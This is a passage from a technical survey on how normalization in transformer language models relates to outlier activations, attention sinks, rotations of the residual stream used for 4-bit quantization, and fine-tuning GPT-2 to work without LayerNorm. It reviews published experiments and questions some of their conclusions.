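|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| $C$, with a stronger penalty on copying | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 |

Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads out its answer, and that outliers are therefore probably functional. A simpler possible explanation is that $C$ inherits the outlier from $D$. $C$ is a sum of transformed copies of $D$, and $P$ starts as the identity, so an outlier in $D$ will carry over to $C$ unless training removes it. Consistent with this, both streams have their outlier at coordinate 22.

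The stronger penalty made that coordinate the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%. Vemula takes this as a sign that the model relies on it more. But a stream that receives fewer copies changes less from layer to layer, so its largest coordinate would tend to stay the same whether or not the model relies on it more.

The outliers in this experiment are also mild. A ratio of 28 is far below the factor of about 1,000 that usually defines a massive activation. In the standard model, the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it closer to an outlier dimension than a massive activation. Vemula trained one model per configuration, and all of them reached similar perplexity, including the one with normalized queries and keys. The experiment is reasonable evidence against the double-role explanation, but it hardly tests whether outliers come from pre-norm, because the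 blocks still normalize their input.

Research on attention residuals addresses the dispute by adding a normalization step instead of removing one. In this design, a layer's input is a weighted average of all earlier outputs, $h_\ell=\sum_i\alpha_i s_i$, instead of their plain sum, and a softmax makes the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted trained models to this design and continued training them. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, kurtosis rose from around 3 to over 100 in the first layer and to between 50 and 70 in later ones. The largest value rose from below 5 to as high as 28.

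They attribute this to the softmax weights having to sum to 1, which leaves no way to contribute nothing. Suppose a layer's input must stay within 0.1 of some reference vector. One earlier output differs from that vector by at most 0.05, while all the others differ from it by at least 1 in roughly the same direction. By their theorem, the softmax must then give the first output at least $(1-0.1)/(0.05+1)$, or 86%, of the total weight. They then let the weights sum to less than 1, both in the averaging over layers and in ordinary attention, and reduced the weight of layers whose attention did little. Together, these changes lowered average kurtosis by 96% across three models.

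The theorem shows why the weights become concentrated but not why activations grow. Luo and colleagues rely on their measurements to link the two. Converting a finished model may also create outliers that would not form in a model trained with attention residuals from the start. Still, the outliers became stronger when the researchers added a softmax and much weaker when they relaxed it, as one would expect if outliers are a workaround for a constraint that normalization imposes.

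## How normalization links massive activations to attention sinks

In most pre-norm language models, the first token of a text has massive activations and also receives a large share of the attention. Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how one leads to the other in released Llama and Qwen models. RMSNorm is the link. It turns a token with a few enormous coordinates into a vector that is almost the same in every text, and many attention heads use that vector as a default target. (A head is one of the parallel units in an attention block, with its own query, key and value matrices.)

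### The path of a first token

Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096 and 64 blocks. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it gives all its attention to itself. For this token, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map of the normalized vector $\tilde x$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(\tilde x)=\sum_{h} W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\,\tilde x .$$

The sum runs over the heads, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the matrix that writes head $h$'s output to the residual stream. The map does not depend on the text that follows. Sun and colleagues find that it turns first tokens toward one direction, $s$.

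The fourth block, an MLP, responds strongly to that direction. It computes

$$F(\tilde x)=W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde x\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that hardly changes large positive numbers. For first tokens, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so each hidden value is a product of two linear functions of $\tilde x$. The output at coordinate $k$ is then a quadratic function. In the few coordinates that develop massive activations, a single term dominates it:

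$$F(\tilde x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top\tilde x)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta .$$

The angle between $\tilde x$ and $s$ is $\theta$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant set by the weights. (The paper's last line has $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which omits the square.) A random vector has a $\cos^2\theta$ of about $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. A vector that points exactly along $s$ produces an output 4,096 times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

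The content of the token hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text, over 98% developed massive activations in each of the seven models they tested. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 out of 32,000 did. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values during training. At later positions, the same items rarely developed massive activations.

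Periods and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way at later positions. In several heads of the early attention blocks, each of these tokens attends mostly to itself, so those heads apply nearly the same linear map to it as to a first token.

The standard MLP design makes massive activations appear abruptly, but they also form without it. In 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, the peak activation was 3,818 with the standard MLP and 3,369 with an older design. When they replaced every MLP with another attention block, the peak was still 637, though the activations built up over several layers.

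In Llama 2 7B, the fourth block writes the large values, and the residual stream carries them forward. Later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, until block 62 cancels the large values by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. Qwen3 8B follows the same pattern: block 14 of 72 writes the large values, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

### A nearly constant vector and a fixed key

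Every block between the jump and the cancellation reads the stream through RMSNorm. Without its gain, RMSNorm cannot return a coordinate larger than $\sqrt d$, because no coordinate of a vector exceeds the vector's length:

$$|\tilde x_i|=\sqrt d\,\frac{|x_i|}{\lVert x\rVert}\le\sqrt d .$$

For Llama 2 7B, the limit is 64. Normalization also shrinks all the other coordinates. If $C$ is the small set of coordinates with massive activations and $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$, the result is approximately

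$$\tilde x\approx\sum_{i\in C}\tilde x_i\,e_i .$$

The values $\tilde x_i$ are nearly the same for every such token, because the large coordinates keep fixed proportions. Two invented tokens of width 4,096 show the effect. Apart from two large coordinates, all their entries have size 1:

| | Large coordinates before | Large coordinates after | Other entries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2,500 and 1,000 | 59.4 and 23.8 | 0.02 |
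| Token B | 1,250 and 500 | 59.4 and 23.7 | 0.05 |

Tokens with massive activations could differ completely in their other 4,094 coordinates, and the next block would still receive almost the same vector for each. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between these tokens approaches 1 after the jump.

A head multiplies this vector by its key matrix, so the resulting key is also nearly constant. Sun and colleagues find that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's space. In some heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than ordinary keys, so the first token becomes an attention sink.

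The score advantage need not be enormous. If the first token's score exceeds those of 999 other tokens by 8, softmax gives it

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+999}\approx 75\%$$

of the attention. In other heads, the queries match the fixed key no better than the rest, and no sink forms.

### What a rotation would change

This account relies heavily on coordinates, but the computation does not need them. Suppose we fold the gains and rotate the whole residual stream, as in the earlier proof. Token A from the example would change as follows:

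| Step | Trained coordinates | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 2,500 and 1,000 in two coordinates | About 42 in a typical coordinate |
| After RMSNorm | 59.4 and 23.8, the rest near 0 | About 1 in a typical coordinate, about 4 in the largest |
| Similarity to token B | Almost 1 | Unchanged |
| Key in each head | Nearly constant | Unchanged |
| Late cancellation | Subtracts the large vector | Subtracts the rotated vector |

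The rotated vector is no longer sparse, but everything else survives. The MLP still detects the direction $s$ because its input matrices rotate to match. Write the token's vector as $x=ac+u$, where $c$ is a fixed direction, $a$ is a large positive number and $u$ is the remainder. If $u$ is small compared with $a$, then

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\approx\sqrt d\,c,$$

whether $c$ lies along an axis or not. Sun and colleagues attribute sinks to both the sparsity and the constancy of the normalized vector. The rotation argument shows that constancy is enough. Keys occupy few dimensions because the vectors that produce them do, and a rotation preserves that.

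Kaul and colleagues describe the extreme case of a rotation that spreads one outlier equally over all coordinates. An outlier of 2,500 would become about 39 in each of 4,096 coordinates. An RMSNorm model can use this rotation, but LayerNorm would remove the rotated outlier when it subtracts the mean.

The gains could still make the axes matter during training. Without gains, RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, so only the gains can make one token's normalized vector longer than another's. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the seventh layer of Qwen3-4B, where the massive activations appear, the first token's normalized vector was much longer than those of other tokens and more concentrated in coordinates with large gains. The MLP then produced most of the growth in the activations. Sun and colleagues report that the embeddings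 of periods and line breaks align with the gains in early layers, which makes their normalized vectors long.

Massive activations also develop without separate gains. But where these gains exist, they give training one axis-dependent way to single out a token.

Alignment with the coordinate axes also matters when editing the model. Shi and colleagues weakened attention sinks by zeroing some of the coordinates with large gains before each attention block. In one fine-tuned model, this raised the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 53.8% to 54.3%. In a randomly rotated model, zeroing a few coordinates would remove only a small part of the first token's vector.

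### Separating sinks from massive activations

Training experiments show that massive activations and attention sinks often do not rise and fall together, although we might expect them to if massive activations supply the fixed key.

In the softmax-1 of Kaul and colleagues, attention shares can sum to less than 1 because the denominator contains an extra 1:

$$\text{softmax-1}(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

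Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator of softmax, so the attention shares can all be close to zero if all the scores are very negative. The added 1 acts like an extra token with a score of zero and a value vector of zero. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, softmax-1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. The average peak activation at the first token fell from 7,018 to 1,134, but at the other tokens it only fell from 1,015 to 968.

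Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated. That fits the outliers at ordinary tokens, but the 84% drop at the first token suggests that its massive activations partly depend on the sink. Sinks and massive activations are more clearly separate in their Llama 2-style model with ordinary softmax. It had an average first-token peak of 4,623, but the first token received the most attention in only 10.5% of query-head pairs, compared with 53% in the GPT-2 model.

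Gated attention gives each head another way to contribute nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output $Y$ by factors between 0 and 1:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $X$ is the current token's normalized vector, $W_\theta$ is learned, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also improved the models, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in one with 15 billion parameters. A model therefore doesn't need attention sinks to perform well if it has an alternative such as this gate.

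Sun and colleagues tested gates and many other changes in their 7-billion-parameter models. They measured sinks with the sink ratio from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), which is the fraction of heads in which some early token receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Change to the model | Sink ratio | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
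| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Attention blocks in place of MLPs | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| One gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate per token, shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Without weight decay, the peak more than tripled while the sink ratio fell. This makes sense if RMSNorm links massive activations to sinks, because once the large coordinates dominate the vector, further growth hardly changes the normalized vector or the key computed from it. Tokens A and B above, for example, produced almost the same normalized vector although one had values twice as large.

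Attention sinks can also persist when massive activations shrink. Replacing MLPs with attention blocks made sinks more common while reducing the peak activation by a factor of six. Sinks also remained common in the models with altered normalization, even when the peak was only 92. Massive activations are thus only one way for a model to produce a recognizable key.

The head-dimension result is weaker evidence that sinks and peaks can be separated, because they fell together. It instead supports the claim that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys. Reducing the head dimension also made the model smaller and worse, so Sun and colleagues ran a second comparison that held the total size of the heads constant. With 512 heads of dimension 8, the sink ratio was 11.0%, far below the 46.0% for 32 heads of dimension 128, but the peak was 1,205.

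The gates had to depend on the current context to suppress sinks. Fixed gates left the sink ratio above 41%, and gates that depended only on the token's position left it at 41.1%. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks work as a kind of gate that can switch a head off for some tokens and not others.

The last row of the table shows the largest separation, but Sun and colleagues computed the sink ratio on sequences of 64 tokens, and this model was never trained to predict at such early positions. It could still have sinks at the later positions where it learned to predict.

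### Large gradients at the sink

The forward pass does not explain why the values grow so large. If a peak of 1,250 gives the same key as one of 2,500, the higher peak has little benefit. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) looks for the reason in the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change.

In the forward pass, token $t$ receives the value vector $v_s$ of token $s$ multiplied by the attention share $a_{ts}$. In the backward pass, the same shares send gradients in the opposite direction. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector is

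$$\nabla_{v_s}L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t .$$

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token, and their gradients have a common component $\mu$. That component then contributes $500\mu$ to the gradient of the first token's value vector. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured gradients at the input of the attention blocks in four released models and several of their own. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

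To reach the residual stream, these gradients pass back through RMSNorm, whose gradient formula, given earlier, divides by the length of the input vector. Chen and colleagues add the gains and prove that RMSNorm multiplies a gradient's length by at most

$$\frac{\max_j|g_j|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},$$

where $g_j$ is the gain of coordinate $j$. With gains of 1, token A has a root-mean-square size of about 42, so its gradient shrinks at least 42-fold. An ordinary token of size 1 has no such guarantee. In their measurements, the tokens with the largest activations had the strongest compression, and the gradient in the residual stream usually changed little from one side of a block to the other. They conclude that massive activations regulate the gradients that sinks produce.

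To test this, they gave the model another way to reduce those gradients. Their method, V-scale, replaces each value vector with

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+c}\,v,$$

where $c$ is a learned positive number. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, and V-scale reduces their gradients the most. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a hundredth of $c$, only 1% to 3% of the gradient passes through, depending on its direction. In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours from 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained. The same happened at 1 billion parameters, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was practically unchanged, at 22.83 compared with 22.84.

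V-scale also shrinks the values in the forward pass, which could have caused the effect. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a 300-million-parameter model with V-scale applied only to the gradients, leaving the forward pass unchanged. Massive activations fell by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This is strong evidence that gradients through the value vectors help produce massive activations.

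The theorem shows that a large activation would compress the gradient, but not that training will enlarge the activation for that reason. Training lowers the loss, and nothing in the loss directly rewards small gradients. The theory also predicts that massive activations will be smaller when there are fewer sinks. The softmax-1 results agree with this prediction, but the model trained only on late positions appears to contradict it, unless that model had sinks that the 64-token measurement missed.

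Like the rescaling hypothesis, the gradient account explains why vectors become long but not why they align with the axes. This is because, apart from the gains, the compression depends only on a vector's length.

### What attention sinks are for

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head do nothing. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend somewhere. If nearly all of its attention goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is close to zero too. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. The head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the special token at the start of the text, which has the smallest value vector of the tokens plotted in the paper.

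RMSNorm can help a model build an attention sink, but the need for one seems to come from softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a head must act after a trigger and do nothing otherwise. It proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve the task, while ReLU attention can solve it without one. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, sinks did not develop in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, where the attention weights need not sum to 1.

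The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. When Kaul and colleagues let all tokens attend to any of the first ten, one of those ten became the sink, with each equally likely.

Barbero and colleagues suggest that so many heads use sinks to do nothing because this limits over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging over many layers can make the tokens' vectors too similar. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. It affected the other tokens much more when they removed the opening token and, with it, the sink.

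However, removing the opening token can damage a model in other ways. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed opening token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma could therefore come from a malfunctioning model as well as from the loss of a mechanism that limited the spread.

Their other evidence avoids this problem. Over-mixing should be worse in larger models and longer texts, so both should produce more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones.

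Sun and colleagues draw a different conclusion about length. The sink ratio collapsed when they removed the training signal from early positions, so they argue that sinks help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for a prediction. The two explanations overlap, since a head that ignores distant tokens also mixes less. But they differ for models trained only to predict late in long texts, which should have many sinks if over-mixing is the main cause. Measuring attention at those late positions would test this.

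Not every attention sink means that a head is idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers. In the first kind, the value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, as the do-nothing account predicts. Sinks of the second kind had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token, which could broadcast shared information. Adding gates to the attention blocks eliminated the first kind but increased the second.

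Language models may have a similar mixture. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes many sink heads as redundant. However, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that also process sound and video, removing heads with similar sink scores can have opposite effects on performance. To tell whether a head is idle, one therefore has to measure the value vector it reads from the first token as well as the share of attention it places there.

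## Rotating trained models and removing their normalization

Researchers have to change a trained model to find out whether it needs its outlier coordinates, or even its normalization layers. Rotating the residual stream removes the outlier coordinates without changing the output. Removing the normalization layers is harder because the model breaks unless researchers retrain it while removing the layers.

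### Merging a rotation into the weights

By the symmetry argument above, we can rotate the residual stream of an RMSNorm model without changing the model's function. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al.) applies this to released models, including some with LayerNorm.

They first convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm by applying the mean-subtracting matrix $M$ to everything that enters the residual stream, and they fold each layer's gains $G$ and shift into the weights that follow.

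*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses the same algebra to prepare separately trained models for merging.

Finally, they choose an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and multiply it in. If $G_f$ holds the gains of the last normalization layer, the three steps together are

$$E\to QME,\quad W_{\text{out}}\to QMW_{\text{out}},\quad W_{\text{in}}\to W_{\text{in}}GQ^\top,\quad W_U\to W_UG_fQ^\top .$$

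One can compute all these products in advance. The new matrices have the same sizes as the old ones, so the rotated model runs at the same speed.

An invented stream of width 4 shows the procedure at work. The gains are 1, and $Q$ has entries of ½ and −½:

| | LayerNorm model | Converted to RMSNorm | Converted and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vector | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
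| Block adds | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3, −1, −1, −1) | (0, 2, 2, 2) |
| Sum | (6, 0, 1, 1) | (4, −2, −1, −1) | (0, 3, 2, 3) |
| After normalization | (1.71, −0.85, −0.43, −0.43) | (1.71, −0.85, −0.43, −0.43) | (0, 1.28, 0.85, 1.28) |

The next matrix now contains $Q^\top$, which turns (0, 1.28, 0.85, 1.28) back into (1.71, −0.85, −0.43, −0.43). The block therefore computes the same result in all three models, but the first coordinate no longer stands out in the rotated stream.

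Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to delete coordinates, so they chose rotations that sort the coordinates by how much the activations vary along them. The best axes differed from block to block, but all blocks share one residual stream, so changing axes between blocks requires an extra multiplication by $Q_\ell Q_{\ell-1}^\top$ that cannot be merged into the weights.

After this rotation, deleting the last 25% of the coordinates raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to 7.24. Pruning the rows or columns with the smallest norms in the original coordinates raised perplexity into the thousands after only a few deletions. The two methods also choose what to delete by different rules, so the change of axes may not explain the whole difference. Still, the original coordinates are a poor choice of units to delete when shrinking the stream.

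### Outliers and 4-bit accuracy after rotation

Outliers do even more damage at 4 bits than at 8, because there are only seven steps on each side of zero instead of 127. If the largest value is 60, every value within about 4.3 of zero rounds to zero.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured the activations that enter the attention and MLP matrices of Llama 2 7B. Their kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers. After a random rotation, it was about 3 in every layer, the value expected without a privileged basis.

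They then reduced weights, activations, and stored keys and values to 4 bits and tested the models on eight common-sense reasoning tasks, where random guessing would score about 35%:

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 66.9% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| 4 bits, no rotation | 36.8% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| 4 bits, rotations merged into the weights | 56.0% | 52.6% | 52.4% |
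| 4 bits, with further rotations while the model runs | 64.0% | 65.5% | 68.6% |

Merged rotations recover much of the lost accuracy and are nearly sufficient with 8-bit activations. Mistral 7B scored 69.4% in that setting.

The choice of rotation affects how well a model performs when quantized to 4 bits. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of Llama 2 7B, and the best scored 13 points higher than the worst. All 100 models compute the same function at full precision, so the differences in score come entirely from rounding.

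Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, usually work better than other random rotations. In *QuaRot*, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6.10 when rotated by a Hadamard matrix and 7.45 when rotated by a random orthogonal matrix. The original model had a perplexity of 5.47.

*DFRot* (2024) traces this gap to the few tokens with massive activations. The gap disappeared in all the Llama models tested when those tokens stayed in 16 bits. Suppose such a token has a single value of 2,500 in a stream of width 4,096. A random rotation spreads it into entries with a typical size of 39 and a maximum near 150, so the quantization steps must be about 21 wide. A Hadamard matrix gives every entry the same size, 39, so the steps can be 5.6 wide, which preserves much more of the rest of the vector.

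In the Hadamard basis, this token's activations therefore have a kurtosis close to 1, well below the 3 expected after a random rotation. The residual stream still has a privileged basis in the statistical sense, but now because its coordinates are unusually even in magnitude.

Liu and colleagues trained the rotation itself to minimize the loss of the low-precision model, while keeping the original weights fixed. On two Llama 3 models, learned rotations scored about 2 points higher than random Hadamard matrices. The paper's reported gain of up to 16.2 points on Mistral 7B is doubtful. Its scores for random matrices on that model, 52.7% and 52.4%, are identical to those for learned rotations without the extra rotations at run time, so one set may be a copying error.

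Rotation also doesn't solve every problem of low precision. With *QuaRot*, the perplexity of Llama 3 70B still rose from 2.86 to 6.66 at 4 bits.

Later methods use the same freedom for other purposes. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weights easier to approximate with compact matrices. *Activation Denoising* (2026) still applies the *QuaRot* rotations by default when it reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits.

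### Parts that cannot rotate for free

Inside an attention head, one can rotate the value vectors as freely as the residual stream. Attention only averages these vectors before the output matrix multiplies the result, so one can merge a rotation into the value matrix and its inverse into the output matrix.

The MLP's hidden layer is different because its activation function works on individual neurons. *QuaRot* and *SpinQuant* leave the neurons as they are, then multiply the values that come out of the activation function by a Hadamard matrix $H$:

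$$W_{\text{down}}\,a=(W_{\text{down}}H^\top)(Ha).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}H^\top$ is fixed, but the model has to compute $Ha$ for every token. Liu and colleagues found that these online rotations increased the running time of Llama 3 8B by about 8% on a laptop processor.

Rotating queries and keys together leaves their dot product unchanged, but Llama-style models encode a token's position between the weight matrices and the dot product. They turn pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the position. A general rotation does not commute with these turns, so *QuaRot* applies its rotation after the turns, while the model runs. The free rotation described earlier applies only to models that encode position elsewhere. In Llama-style models, one can merge only rotations within the same pairs into the weights, so the architecture privileges particular pairs of coordinates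 but no axes within a pair.

The residual stream's basis is privileged in its statistics, often extremely so, but the trained function does not depend on it. This result agrees with the rotation test of Elhage and colleagues and extends it to much larger models with per-coordinate gains. Unlike an explanation that refers to an MLP neuron, one that relies on the number of a stream coordinate, such as coordinate 1415 of Llama 2 7B, is specific to one of infinitely many equivalent sets of weights.

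### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Rotation leaves the division by the vector's length in place. That division complicates interpretability because the effect of each component on the output depends on everything else in the stream. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each token's own standard deviation with a constant $\bar\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta_j .$$

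The remaining formula is a linear map plus a constant, so one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, as with BatchNorm after training.

When this change was made everywhere at once, GPT-2 Small could not be recovered, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN. Heimersheim therefore froze the normalization layers one at a time while fine-tuning the model on web text, starting with those before the MLPs, then those for the inputs to queries and keys, then those for the inputs to values, and then the final normalization. The first token and the end-of-text tokens had much larger standard deviations, so they used a separate constant until near the end of the process. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

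Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty on differences in length between tokens,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathrm E\bigl[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\bigr],$$

where $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of the vector at position $s$ of text $b$, just before the final normalization. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary tokens. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorm intact:

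| Model | Loss on web text, with LayerNorm | Loss on web text, without | Gap | Gap to the original model on filtered Pile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A gap of 0.025 means about 2.5% higher perplexity. These gaps are small, but longer fine-tuning did not close them. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

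The last column uses the Pile, a varied text collection, after removing sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. The two models' losses covered a similar range on 99.9% of the data, so the model without LayerNorm must have had an average loss above 100,000 on the remaining 0.1%.

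LayerNorm may have protected the original model here, because it gives every vector the same length before the gain. With a constant divisor, an unusually long vector remains unusually long. An average over familiar text would not reveal this function of LayerNorm.

### First tokens and logit attribution

In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 at the third layer. In the version without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty on unequal lengths discourages this growth, but Baroni and colleagues also saw the growth disappear in runs without the penalty.

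Freezing the divisor creates pressure for the model to change. LayerNorm scales a vector seven times as long as usual back to normal size before it enters the next block, whereas a constant divisor leaves it seven times too large.

Attention sinks mostly survived the removal of normalization, so a trained model does not need it to keep its sinks. The share of heads in which the first token received at least 30% of the attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, which gives its heads another way to recognize the first token. Llama-style models lack such vectors, so the result might differ for them.

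The benefit for interpretability depends on the method. Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes to the scores for the next token, called logits. If $r$ is the final stream and $c$ is the component's output, the true direct effect is

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r)-W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c).$$

The usual estimate of the effect of removing $c$ keeps the divisor fixed. If removing a head shortens the stream by 10%, all the other contributions grow by about 11%, which the estimate leaves out. Across the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. It was 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and exactly zero without LayerNorm, as expected from the algebra.

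Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations from one prompt with those from another. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a major source of the method's errors, but the errors were about the same in GPT-2 Small with and without LayerNorm. Other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause most of the errors.

### Neurons that act through the normalization scale

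Some neurons in the last MLP have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that these neurons act through the final normalization to control how confident the prediction is.

The matrix $W_U$ maps a few directions of the stream to almost zero. In GPT-2 Small, it has 768 singular values, which measure how much it scales different directions, and they drop to almost zero near the 755th. The confidence neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. When such a neuron becomes more active, the stream vector gets longer, the final normalization divides by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together.

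Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If a neuron adds a perpendicular vector 1.73 times as long as the existing stream, the total length doubles and the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the probability is spread more evenly among them.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing neurons at their average activation, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference to the effect on the loss. For six confidence neurons, it made the effect much smaller. They found the same kind of neuron in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The last two use RMSNorm, so the mechanism does not require LayerNorm.

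The mechanism closely resembles the rescaling that Qiu and colleagues propose for outlier dimensions. In both cases, a large component increases the divisor but has little effect on the output of the next matrix. However, the confidence neurons write to directions that have little effect on the output of $W_U$, and these need not be coordinate axes, so the mechanism would work equally well after a rotation.

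Removing LayerNorm disables confidence neurons. Baroni and colleagues found that the same three confidence neurons were the strongest in each version of GPT-2 Medium. Fixing their activations at their averages raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning rather than from removing LayerNorm.

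The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the lower calibration error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect the loss of the confidence neurons is only part of the cause.

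### Limits of the removal experiments

The evidence supports the claim that a GPT-2 model can learn to work almost as well without LayerNorm. The original paper goes further and concludes that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. But the unmodified model depends on LayerNorm's divisors, since it fails when they are all frozen. Fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens could build new mechanisms that replace normalization, and the shorter first-token vectors show that the model's internals do change. Findings about the modified model may therefore not hold for the original model.

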